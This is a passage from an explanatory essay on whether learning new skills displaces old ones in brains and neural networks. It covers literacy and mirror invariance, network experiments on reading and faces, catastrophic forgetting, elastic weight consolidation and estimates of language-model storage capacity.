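| Learned to read as adults | 679 ms | 706 ms | 747 ms |
| Learned to read at school | 599 ms | 623 ms | 637 ms |

Mirror images slowed both groups of readers by about 25 milliseconds and did not slow the illiterate group. Because the groups differed so much in overall speed, Kolinsky and Fernandes compared them with a relative measure:

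interference = (time for mirrored − time for identical) / (time for mirrored + time for identical)

The averages in the table work out to about 0.02 for both groups of readers. By this measure, readers had significantly more interference than the illiterate adults (P = 0.028). Differences in schooling are less likely to distort this comparison than the tests of face recognition, because it compares each person's speed with mirrored pictures to their own speed with identical ones.

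The results for abstract shapes were less clear. Mirror images slowed all three groups, but they lowered accuracy only among the readers, by about 3.5 percentage points. Across both experiments, people who were better at telling mirror images apart tended to lose more accuracy when they had to ignore the difference (a correlation of 0.39 among 38 people). This suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from the new skill, although there was no such correlation for response times.

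For familiar objects, it is hard to call this a loss of ability, because readers recognised mirrored objects as accurately as identical ones and were more accurate than the illiterate adults in every condition. They lost some of the ease with which people ignore mirror reversal when it is irrelevant, but gained the ability to notice it when it matters. Extra cortex would not obviously remove the conflict, since one task requires people to notice orientation and the other requires them to ignore it.

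Readers also keep much of the old habit of treating mirror images as the same, known as mirror invariance. Kolinsky and Fernandes describe brain scans of fluent readers that used the drop in a brain area's response when the same thing is shown again. The word area's response dropped when a picture of an object followed its mirror image, but not when a word or letter did. This suggests that the area still treated mirrored objects as equivalent, but not mirrored writing. *Mirror-image discrimination in the literate brain* (Nakamura, Makuuchi and Nakajima, 2014) likewise describes literacy as partly suppressing mirror invariance, which implies that the habit survives.

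People can even read accurately while still treating some letters and their mirror images as the same. *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students* (2025) reports that these students recognised words about as accurately as other students and processed reversible letters, such as b and d, in much the same way. But they still treated a letter such as f, whose mirror image is not a letter, as equivalent to its reflection.

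### When half the cortex is gone

Competition should be easiest to see when the brain has much less visual cortex. Surgeons sometimes remove part or all of one hemisphere from a child whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, and the remaining hemisphere then has to handle both words and faces. Liu, Granovetter and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex*, describe their earlier study of 39 people who had surgery on an entire hemisphere in childhood. The patients averaged about 85% correct both at telling words apart and at telling faces apart, compared with 92% for people with intact brains.

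The deficit is real but small for the amount of tissue involved, and competition between words and faces may not be the cause. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* (Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues, 2024) compared nine patients who had lost the relevant visual cortex on one side with 12 patients who had had surgery elsewhere in the brain and 21 people who had had none. The nine were less accurate with faces and objects, but not with words. The deficit with objects suggests that having one hemisphere instead of two impairs recognition more generally. In the remaining hemisphere, the researchers found no difference between the groups in how selectively areas responded to faces, objects or words, or in how well they distinguished individual examples.

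Liu and colleagues also followed three patients over time and saw something much closer to replacement than in the French schoolchildren. A girl, TC, had lost visual cortex on the left. Between the ages of 13 and 15, her right hemisphere became more selective for words relative to faces, and some patches that had strongly preferred faces came to strongly prefer words. A boy, UD, had lost the corresponding cortex on the right, and his left hemisphere shifted towards faces over five scans. Selectivity for objects stayed stable in both patients. A third patient, OT, whose surgery had spared this cortex, showed no such shift.

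These are only two cases, and the statistical tests treated thousands of neighbouring voxels as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The scores also compared faces directly with words, which biases the results towards showing competition. TC's reorganisation had also started before surgery, since her word area was already on the right at the first scan.

Even so, TC and UD scored in the normal range on tests of face memory and object matching. Of the four patients with damage to this part of visual cortex or the whole hemisphere, only KN, who had lost the entire left hemisphere, scored outside that range. KN had trouble remembering bicycles as well as faces, which again suggests a general deficit. A brain can therefore give more of its remaining visual cortex to words and still recognise faces normally. If one hemisphere can support both skills this well,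 a child with two healthy hemispheres probably has enough visual cortex for faces even after learning to read.

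## What happens when an artificial network learns to read?

Researchers can copy an artificial network, teach one copy to recognise words, and train the other for just as long on what it already knew. This is close to comparing a reader with the same person without schooling, which nobody can do. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) used a design of this kind in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*. They mainly wanted to find out how a network represents letters and their order, but they also measured whether it became worse at recognising objects.

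### Adding words to an image network

Their network, CORnet-Z, is a small convolutional network, meaning that it slides small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture so it can detect the same feature wherever it appears. Its layers correspond roughly to stages of the visual system, from the first visual area of the cortex (V1) to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where the human word area lies.

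Agrawal and Dehaene first trained five instances of the network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 50 passes through about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. They then added 1,000 output units to each, one per written word, and trained the whole network for another 30 passes on the same photographs mixed with 1.3 million pictures of words. The words varied in position, size and font, and the test fonts did not appear in training. They ran this second stage separately for French, English, Chinese, Telugu, Malayalam and two bilingual mixtures, starting from the same five networks each time, which produced 35 "literate" networks. These networks could read only in a narrow sense, since they matched a picture of a word to one of 1,000 labels and learned nothing about its sound or meaning.

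Learning words had almost no effect on the networks' ability to recognize photographs. Without word training, their first guess was right for 36.8% of photographs, compared with 36.4% (±0.4 points) with it, so the true drop may be close to zero. Accuracy on words was 88.2% for French and between 87.5% and 95.5% for the other languages. Words were easier than photographs because they appeared on a plain background.

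The low score on photographs makes this result more informative. Larger networks name most ImageNet pictures correctly, so CORnet-Z probably had too little capacity from the start, and more training did not help. If words had needed much capacity of their own, its accuracy on objects should have fallen further. However, the network also grew slightly when it learned to read. Each new output unit connected to all 512 units in the layer below, which added 512,000 weights used only for words.

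### Old features, new words

After training, the networks had something like a visual word form area. A unit counted as word-selective if its response to words exceeded its response to faces, houses, bodies and tools by three standard deviations. In the layer just below the output, networks trained only on photographs had 4.2 such units on average, and literate networks had between 40 and 100. As in brain scans, a unit could pass this test without responding any less to objects. A network can therefore develop many word-selective units and still recognise objects almost as well as before.

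The networks built these units from simpler features. Units in the first layer responded to parts of letters at fixed places in the picture. In the next layers, some units responded to a letter only if it had a blank space on one side, as the first and last letters of a word do. Later layers combined these signals into units that responded to, for example, a G at the start of a word, wherever the word was in the picture. In the layer below the output, 83% of the word-selective units encoded a letter's place in the word. Coarse filters in the first layer supplied most of the information about blank spaces, and fine filters supplied the shapes of the letters.

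Edges, curves and blank backgrounds also help a network recognise objects. Agrawal and Dehaene suggest that a unit that responds to the letter O might respond to a picture of a ball too. The two bilingual mixtures show that languages share more units when they are more similar. Nearly all units selective for French words also responded to English words, and vice versa, but only 75% of units selective for Chinese words responded to English words.

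Other studies suggest that object recognition provides much of what is needed for reading. *General object-based features account for letter perception* (2022) trained networks on letters, objects or both, and compared them with people who were searching for letters or categorising them. The features of object-trained networks best predicted which letters people found similar, and adding training on letters did not improve the match. A conference abstract, *Unveiling the origin of the word-specific area with the object space model*, reports that a network trained only on objects could distinguish words fairly well. If most of the necessary features exist before reading lessons begin, learning to read should have little need to displace other abilities.

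### Half the pictures were old

While the networks learned to read, half of their training material was still the old photographs, so mistakes on objects still raised the loss. The experiment therefore shows that one set of weights could serve both skills with at most a little crowding out. It does not test for overwriting, because no network learned to read without also practising objects.

If the network had been trained on words alone, its accuracy on objects would probably have collapsed, as accuracy on the ones did in McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. The loss would not have penalised mistakes on photographs, and every example would have trained the network not to answer with an object. Some of that collapse might have been masking. The lower layers might still have distinguished a dog from a chair even though the output units for objects no longer responded. Researchers could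 test this by freezing the lower layers and retraining only the output units on photographs.

The experiment also leaves out two skills that matter in the human case. The networks never learned to tell one person's face from another's, so their accuracy on objects is weak evidence about the loss of face recognition that some neuroscientists suspect in readers. They also had no special training in treating mirror images as the same. Developers often flip training photographs at random to teach this, but Agrawal and Dehaene did not, because flipping would also have produced mirror writing. Learning to read might weaken this skill in an artificial network, as it does in people, but the experiment could not have shown that.

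### Faces and objects in one network

In *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?* (2019), Dobs, Kell and colleagues used VGG16, a larger convolutional network. They trained one network to identify 1,000 people and another to sort photographs into 600 object categories. A third network learned both tasks at once, from batches of faces and objects that alternated throughout training.

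The two single-task networks had learned different features. To show this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activity in each network's next-to-last layer to sort new pictures into ten groups, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier sorted objects correctly 88% of the time using the object network's features and 50% using the face network's. It sorted faces correctly 100% of the time using the face network's features and 65% using the object network's.

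Despite these differences, sharing a network lowered accuracy only slightly. The network that shared every layer except the last identified 93.99% of faces correctly, compared with 94.60% for the face network. On objects it scored 55.37%, compared with 57.22% for the object network. It came this close even though it had only about half as many weights as the two separate networks combined. Still, both losses are larger than chance would explain. They can't come from later training overwriting earlier learning, because faces and objects were mixed throughout. They may reflect a little crowding out, or the training settings may not have been ideal for the combined task.

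Dobs and colleagues also built networks that shared their early layers and then split into a face branch and an object branch. Those that split only after the last convolutional stage again did slightly worse than separate networks. This suggests that face and object recognition can share early features freely and that most of the small drop in performance arises near the end of the network.

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues later found that a network shared by the two tasks had separated faces from objects, though nothing in its design required this. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, its early stages used general visual machinery and its final stages used parts dedicated to faces. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. Nancy Kanwisher, one of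 the researchers, concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

A network can develop separate parts for words and faces simply because they work well. So if brain scans of people who can and cannot read show separate areas for the two, this is not necessarily the result of competition for space. The comparison between the network and the brain is imperfect, since the network learned both tasks from the beginning, while a child has years of experience with faces before learning to read.

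Some pairs of tasks share a network less well. In *A tale of two lexica*, Avcu, Hwang and colleagues (2023) trained one network to work out how a spoken word is pronounced, another to work out its meaning, and a third to do both. The combined network developed less useful features than the specialised ones. The two tasks group the same words differently. "Cats" and "cast" each differ from "cat" by one sound, but only "cats" is close to it in meaning.

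Sharing units between tasks can hurt performance for reasons other than a shortage of room. Han and Sereno (2024), in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, describe networks that had to identify and locate each object in a picture. A network with two separate pathways learned faster and was more accurate than a single-pathway network with the same number of units, and its advantage grew with the number of objects. The single-pathway network had more weights, because every unit in one layer could connect to every unit in the next. Han and Sereno suggest that the two-pathway network did better because it had fewer weights to train on a limited number of examples.

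A conference abstract, *Computational Advantages of Pathway Specialization for Object Recognition and Visually-guided Grasping*, reports a similar result for networks of matched capacity. A network with separate late pathways learned to grasp objects in fewer passes than one with a single pathway, and was as good at recognising objects as a network trained only for that. The researchers attribute this to less interference between the tasks in the late layers.

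So how much a new skill interferes with old ones depends a good deal on which skill it is. Naming an object requires a network to ignore the object's position, which it needs in order to locate the object. Recognizing words rarely conflicts with recognizing photographs in this way, which may be why CORnet-Z could do both so easily.

### A child and a fine-tuned model

A child learning to read is more like Agrawal and Dehaene's networks than like a language model fine-tuned only on new material. The child keeps recognising faces and objects between reading lessons, so those skills stay in use. Fine-tuning exercises a model's old skills only if the developer includes examples of them in the training data or the new task needs them.

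The brain may also mix in old experience by itself. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the complementary learning systems theory, partly in response to McCloskey and Cohen's finding. They argued that a single memory system could not both learn quickly and preserve old knowledge. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, quickly stores each new experience in a pattern of activity that overlaps little with others. The cortex learns slowly and stores related things in overlapping patterns, which lets it generalise. The hippocampus later reactivates recent memories, especially during sleep and rest, and each reactivation changes the cortex a little. Because these reactivations are mixed with other experiences, the cortex can absorb new knowledge without losing the old.

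McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly illustrated this with a small network already trained on facts about animals and plants. They taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but does not fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned the new facts quickly but became less accurate about other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the old examples, it learned more slowly but retained the old facts.

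The theory is mainly about how people remember facts and events, so it is unclear how much replay protects a visual skill such as recognising faces. A child probably needs little replay to keep that skill, because they practise it whenever they see a face. Replay matters more for knowledge that a person rarely uses. Language models have no replay unless a developer adds it, for example by having the model generate its own practice material.

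The layout of the brain is another difference, and here the artificial network may have the advantage. Blauch and colleagues describe a theory in which words and faces compete for cortex that receives fine detail from the centre of gaze. The theory predicts that competition affects objects and scenes much less, because objects place less demand on central vision and scenes rely more on the edges of the visual field. If the theory is right, words and faces could compete for a particular patch of cortex even when the brain as a whole has plenty of room.

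The 512 units below CORnet-Z's output have no such neighbourhoods. Each connects to every output unit, so the network can use any of them equally well for a word. The units within a layer of a language model also have no fixed neighbours. Local shortages are therefore less likely than in a brain, so when a large model loses a skill after fine-tuning, the cause is more likely to be something else.

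Timing matters too. Children learn to read while their face recognition is still improving, but developers usually fine-tune a model after pretraining, when its other skills have stopped improving. The closest equivalent of blocking is a change in the pretraining data. If a developer adds code and leaves out other text to make room, the model may end up worse at other skills than it would have been, even though it never lost a skill it had already learned.

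### Four predictions for large models

The evidence from readers and image networks suggests four predictions about large language models, but none of the experiments tested such a model.

Literate adults recognise faces at least as well as illiterate adults, and the literate networks recognised objects almost as well as before. These old skills may have survived because they were already strong, but they also stayed in use. McCloskey and Cohen's network had learned the ones addition facts perfectly and still lost them when they were dropped from training. If strong skills in language models also collapse after narrow fine-tuning, then practice rather than strength probably protects old skills in readers.

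Losses should fall mostly on related skills that are weak or still growing. The evidence for this prediction is thin, because it rests on the shrinking response to limbs in children and the possible limits on growth at the edges of the left face area, neither of which is a measured loss of ability. The face and object networks don't settle the question either, because the result depends on how losses are measured. The shared network lost more accuracy on objects, its weaker skill, than on faces (1.85 percentage points against 0.61), but its errors rose proportionally more on faces (about 11%, against about 4% on objects). A test of this prediction on language models would therefore need to set in advance how to compare losses between strong and weak skills.

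Skills that stay in the training mix should survive. This is the best-supported of the four predictions, because it fits the literate networks, the overlapping stages of arithmetic and the daily life of a schoolchild. It would fail if a model lost a skill despite plenty of continued practice, which would point to a shortage of room or a conflict between the old task and the new one. The prediction also doesn't specify how much old material is enough. Agrawal and Dehaene used equal numbers of old and new pictures, and a developer would want to pay for far less old material if a small amount would do.

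Finally, some old skills should improve, most likely those that use the same features as the new one. Learning to read improves people's ability to tell mirror images apart. In the artificial networks, learning one script strengthened responses to scripts the network had never trained on, especially similar ones. For example, English training produced more units selective for Malayalam, which has rounded letters, than for Chinese. These changes in the networks were in activity, and accuracy on photographs did not rise. Any improvement in a language model may therefore be limited to skills very close to the new one.

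## Why does learning a second task damage the first?

McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network had room for both the ones and the twos, yet training on the twos alone destroyed its answers to the ones. A short calculation shows what causes this damage and why it can affect even a perfectly learned ability. In the calculation, A is the old task and B is the new one.

### What a training step on B does to A

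The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. A training step on B changes the weights by −η times B's gradient, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, it changes A's loss by approximately

change in A's loss ≈ −η (p · q) + ½ η² (q · Hq)

Here p is A's gradient and q is B's. The dot product p · q multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds the results. H is a table of second derivatives, which measure how quickly A's slopes change as the weights move. The last term therefore depends on how sharply A's loss curves in the direction of the step.

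Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, define transfer and interference by the sign of the dot product between two tasks' gradients. A positive sign means transfer, where a step that improves one task also improves the other, and a negative sign means interference, where the step makes the other task worse. For unrelated skills, the dot product may be close to zero. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.006 between the average gradients of algorithmic and algebra tasks in a language model with 4 billion weights, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

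Once a network has learned A well, A's loss is near a minimum and its slopes are near zero. The first term almost vanishes and the curvature term dominates. At a minimum the loss cannot curve downwards, so in this approximation training on B can only leave A alone or make it worse. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, apply the same reasoning to a whole period of training on B. If Δ is the total change in the weights, then

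damage to A ≈ ½ (Δ · HΔ) ≤ ½ × (largest curvature) × (distance moved)²

Moving the weights twice as far in the same direction therefore does about four times as much damage. The damage also depends on the direction, and the "weight cliffs" that French described are directions in which the loss curves very steeply. A large network may also have many directions that are nearly flat for A, and its weights can move a long way along those with little forgetting.

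Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Some of their training settings favour flat minima, such as small batches, a high learning rate that later falls, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Using these settings for both tasks cut forgetting to about a twelfth, from 19.4 to 1.6 on their measure. Forgetting was 4.8 when they used them only for the first task and 12.5 when they used them only for the second. If the curvature of A's loss causes much of the damage, the settings should matter more for the first task, as they did here. But the settings also affect how far the weights move, and the approximation can fail badly over long distances. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) later applied the same bound to fine-tuned language models.

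### A network with two weights

A minimal example is a network with two weights and no hidden layer. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is the squared error. Task A has one training example, the input (1, 0), which should give 1. The weights (1, 0) solve it perfectly. Task B also has one training example, an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to A's, about (0.5, 0.87), which should give 0. With the weights from task A, it gives 0.5.

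B's gradient always lies along B's input, so training on B can move the weights only along that line. Training stops when B's output reaches 0, at weights of about (0.75, −0.43). By then, A's output has dropped from 1 to 0.75 and its loss has risen from 0 to 0.0625. The curvature formula gives exactly this increase because the squared error of a linear network has no terms beyond second order.

Yet weights of about (1, −0.58) solve both tasks, so the network had enough capacity and the damage is overwriting. Training missed this joint solution because it was 0.58 from the starting weights, while the nearest solution to the second task was 0.5 away. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, show that in any linear network with more weights than a task needs, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the nearest weights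 that solve the current task, whether or not they solve earlier ones.

Alternating between the tasks repairs the damage. If the network keeps switching between A and B, its output on A after successive rounds of B is 0.75, then 0.94, then 0.98. Evron and colleagues prove that, when one set of weights can solve both tasks, training on either task never moves the network further from that solution. Replay works for a similar reason, because mistakes on the old task keep pulling the weights back.

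### Protecting the weights that matter

In the example, A's input has a zero in the second place, so only the first weight affects A's loss. The loss has no curvature along the second weight, which can change freely. A better training method would keep the first weight fixed and solve B by changing the second.

This is the idea behind elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. After the network has learned A, the method adds a penalty to B's loss:

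total loss = loss on B + sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (new weight − old weight)²

Each weight has its own F, taken from the Fisher information. Near a minimum, F equals the second derivative of A's loss with respect to that weight, and computing it requires only first derivatives. The penalty is an estimate of the curvature damage, and λ sets how much A matters compared with B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more for A.

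In the two-weight network, elastic weight consolidation finds the joint solution at any positive λ, because both the penalty and B's loss are zero there. Penalizing changes to both weights equally would only shorten the move along B's line. At one setting, A's output would be 0.875 and B's 0.25, so both would be wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same contrast in a real network. They made a series of tasks from pictures of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. With equal springs, it kept much more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in its error rate. They also trained a network on ten Atari games, counting human-level play as 1 point per game. With ordinary training,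 its total score never reached 1. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several games, though that network also had a few weights reserved for each game.

The inspiration came from biology. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things. In experiments that Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe, erasing these synapses made the mice forget the skill.

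The method's weakness is that it penalises changes to each weight separately. Suppose A's input had been (0.71, 0.71). Both weights would then matter equally, and elastic weight consolidation would act like equally stiff springs on both. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would not affect A, but the penalty would still discourage it. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, analysed a version that accounts for such combinations. In a linear network with plenty of spare weights, it preserved the old task almost perfectly without reducing transfer, unless the two tasks had the same input features. The one-weight-at-a-time version was much less reliable in theory, but performed nearly as well as a fuller version when Hiratani tried both in a network with a hidden layer.

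### Similar inputs, different answers

The two-weight network's forgetting depends on the angle between the inputs and on whether they need similar answers. When B's target is 0, training on B changes A's output from 1 to 1 − cos²(angle). At 90 degrees the output stays at 1, and at 10 degrees it falls to 0.03, so the network has lost almost everything it learned from A. If B's target were 1, training on B at 10 degrees would change A's output only from 1 to about 1.02.

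Hiratani worked this out for linear networks with many inputs and outputs. In the model, a few hidden variables generate both the input and the correct output of each task. Input similarity, i, is the correlation between the ways the two tasks turn these variables into inputs. Output similarity, o, is the corresponding correlation for outputs. If the network has many more inputs than there are hidden variables, then on average

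transfer to B = i(2o − i)

retention of A = 1 − i²(i² − 2io + 1)

Both have a maximum of 1, for perfect performance. Zero means no better than an untrained network, and a negative value means worse. The formulas give, for example:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Transfer to B | Retention of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

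A second task ruins both learning and memory when it requires new answers to familiar inputs, but does little harm when it pairs new inputs with familiar answers. Hiratani found the same difference in a network with a hidden layer that learned handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels left the old task largely intact, but changing the required outputs pushed both transfer and retention below zero. The shuffled-pixel tests of elastic weight consolidation are therefore relatively mild.

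Some earlier studies concluded that moderately similar tasks interfere most. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021), for instance, reports this for tasks that depend on similar features. In Hiratani's formulas, retention also dips at moderate similarity when the two tasks have identical outputs, but it never falls below 0.94, and conflicting answers do far more damage.

The arithmetic network had a conflict of this kind, because 4+1 and 4+2 activated most of the same input units but needed different answers. Learning to read mostly doesn't create this conflict, because written words look unlike faces and readers respond to them differently from the start. Mirror images such as b and d are an exception, because they look alike but need different responses. This may be why the best candidate for a loss caused by reading also involves mirror images.

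### Lumpers and splitters

People and networks show a similar trade-off between transfer and interference when they learn the same tasks. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues tested 305 adults online and trained a small linear network, or "twin", for each person on the same examples in the same order.

Volunteers had to learn where imaginary plants grow on a circular planet. On each trial, they marked a plant's summer location on a dial, saw the right answer, and then did the same for winter. Within a task, the winter location was always a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. Volunteers practised with six plants (task A), then with six new ones (task B), without warning that the task had changed. In task B, the angle stayed the same for 103 people, shifted by 30 degrees for 101 (the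 Near group), and shifted by 180 degrees for another 101 (the Far group). Everyone then returned to the first six plants, but without seeing the correct winter answers.

An old rule helped most when the new one was similar. Holton and colleagues measured accuracy from 0 (the opposite side of the dial) to 1 (exactly right). When the new plants appeared, the Far group's accuracy fell by about 0.24 more than that of the group whose rule stayed the same, and by about 0.18 more than the Near group's. But when people returned to task A, the Near group's probability of mistakenly using task B's rule was about 0.2 higher than the Far group's. This comparison excluded 28 people who had never learned the second rule. The networks showed the same pattern more strongly, applying the new rule to the old plants in the Near condition and going back to the old rule in the Far condition.

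In the networks, each plant had its own input unit, so training on task B could not change the weights leading from task A's plants to the hidden layer. Any damage had to come from the next set of weights, which all the plants shared. In the Near condition, the old and new plants produced activity in the same two-dimensional plane of the hidden layer, so adjusting the shared weights for one set changed the answers for the other. In the Far condition, the network developed a second plane at right angles to the first. This took longer to learn but left the old answers unchanged, as inputs at 90 degrees did in the two-weight network.

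Of the 80 volunteers analysed in the Near group, 38 used the new rule when they returned to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people "lumpers" and the other 42 "splitters". The researchers reproduced much of the difference in neural networks by changing the size of the initial weights. Networks that start with small weights tend to build compact features around the rule (the "rich" regime), while those that start with large weights rely more on their random initial features (the "lazy" regime).

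| Accuracy | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when task B began | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Winter location of a plant that never had winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer locations, which must be memorised | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Splitters were better at remembering individual plants, and they recalled more accurately whether a plant had first appeared early or halfway through the study (90% against 76%). Lumpers were better at applying the rule, so their errors did not come simply from a lack of effort.

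In this experiment, "interference" means only the chance of using the wrong rule. In the Near group, the wrong rule put the answer only 30 degrees off, which lowered accuracy by 0.17. A lumper who used the wrong rule had not necessarily forgotten the old one. Some may have remembered it but assumed that the newer rule now applied everywhere, which would be closer to masking than to overwriting. Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity, so it is unknown whether people also keep dissimilar tasks in separate patterns. They also don't know whether someone who lumps in this task would do so in another.

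Holton and colleagues call the trade-off between transfer and interference fundamental, because sharing features produces both. Hiratani's result suggests it is less fundamental, since a network with spare weights can keep the benefits of sharing if its training protects the right combinations of weights. If so, the trade-off comes from ordinary gradient descent and not necessarily from a lack of capacity. When Holton and colleagues added elastic weight consolidation, replay or separate modules to their networks, none of the networks behaved like the splitters, who avoided interference but generalised poorly. They suggest that the brain's own protective mechanisms may need more time than the experiment's roughly 35 minutes.

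### One task at a time

Practice schedules affect people and networks differently. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had about 200 adults decide which trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden, how well a tree grew depended on how leafy it was, and in the other, on how many branches it had. The volunteers had to learn these rules by trial and error, with 200 trials per garden. One group finished all 200 trials in one garden before moving to the other (blocked practice), another switched at random (interleaved practice), a third switched every 20 trials, and a fourth switched every 2. In the final test, the gardens alternated at random, with new trees and no feedback.

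The group that practised in two long blocks did best overall, with a moderate advantage of about half a standard deviation over the interleaved group. The advantage held even on trials where the garden had just changed, although the blocked group had switched gardens only once in training. Their answers suggested that they had learned two separate rules, while volunteers who had practised both gardens together more often used a single rule for both that blended leafiness and branchiness.

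A convolutional network did the opposite. With interleaved practice, it soon reached its highest possible accuracy on both gardens, so one set of weights could handle both. With blocked practice, its accuracy on the earlier garden dropped to chance after each switch, even though the garden was visible in every picture. Unlike the tasks in Holton's Far condition, which had separate input units, these tasks used the same kinds of trees but needed different answers, which is the harmful combination in Hiratani's analysis.

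Prior knowledge may explain part of the human advantage. In a further experiment, Flesch and colleagues first asked people to arrange pictures of trees by similarity. Those who already tended to sort them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked practice. To give the network comparable prior knowledge, the researchers trained a second network to compress and reconstruct tree pictures, without gardens or rewards. Using the second network's features reduced the first network's forgetting but did not eliminate it. The benefit of blocked practice for people also depended on the rule. When the correct choice required combining leafiness and branchiness, blocked and interleaved practice led to equal accuracy, although the blocked group still kept the two rules more separate.

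This does not explain why mixing tasks would make people worse. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* explores the possibility that the brain's signal for the current task fades slowly. If the garden changes on every trial, the signal for the last garden would then mix with the signal for the present one, while in a long block the signal would stay clear. The model combines this fading signal with a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together, so that each task comes to use its own units.

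*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* found that blocked practice also helped people learn the typical plots of different kinds of stories. Blocked practice isn't always better, though. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano' and colleagues (2025) taught people a spatial task and a conceptual one. When the tasks had a similar structure, interleaving hurt performance and blocked practice improved it, but only if people learned the conceptual task first.

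## Can a network run out of room for new abilities?

McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network forgot how to add one when it learned to add two, although one set of weights could have handled both. If a network is small enough, or has already learned enough, no set of weights can handle both the old abilities and a new one. Researchers estimate how much a network can hold by how many bits of information its weights can store, or by how many features (such as "this text is in French") a layer can represent without confusing them.

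### How many bits a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts about invented people to measure how much information language models can store. They drew each person's birthday, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, wrote the facts out in English and trained models on the text from scratch. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birthday chosen from 67,200 equally likely dates takes about 16 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 65,500. The facts about one person come to about 48 bits, not counting the name.

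Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy on these facts to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes levelled off at about 2 bits per weight after enough training. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could hold the facts about roughly 40 million of these people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

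A model stores 2 bits of knowledge per weight only if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. If each fact appears 100 times, the model stores about 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored only a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge that appeared 100 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced this loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The marker did not add capacity, so the models trained without it had room for many facts that they failed to learn.

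Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so a string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer extra bits are needed to write it down, which gives a measure of storage:

bits stored = bits in the strings − bits still needed with the model's help

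As the researchers added strings, the amount stored rose, then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the best possible weights.

The two estimates differ partly because the teams measured different material in different ways. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range as 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with a billion weights could therefore store 250 to 500 megabytes, while the weights take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

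This capacity is tiny compared with the text that models train on. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 0.002 bits per token. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of it and became better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model that cannot store every passage separately has to store what the passages share.

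A full network can therefore keep learning, at least for a while, by replacing details with general patterns. The limit in bits restricts how many unrelated facts the network can store. We can infer much less from it about skills, because neither study measured how many bits a skill such as translation takes to store.

### More features than dimensions

The other kind of capacity concerns a layer's activity. In a layer with 4,096 units, this is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. In a common simplified model, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the layer's activity is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, but a layer can represent more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.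 The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of superposition.

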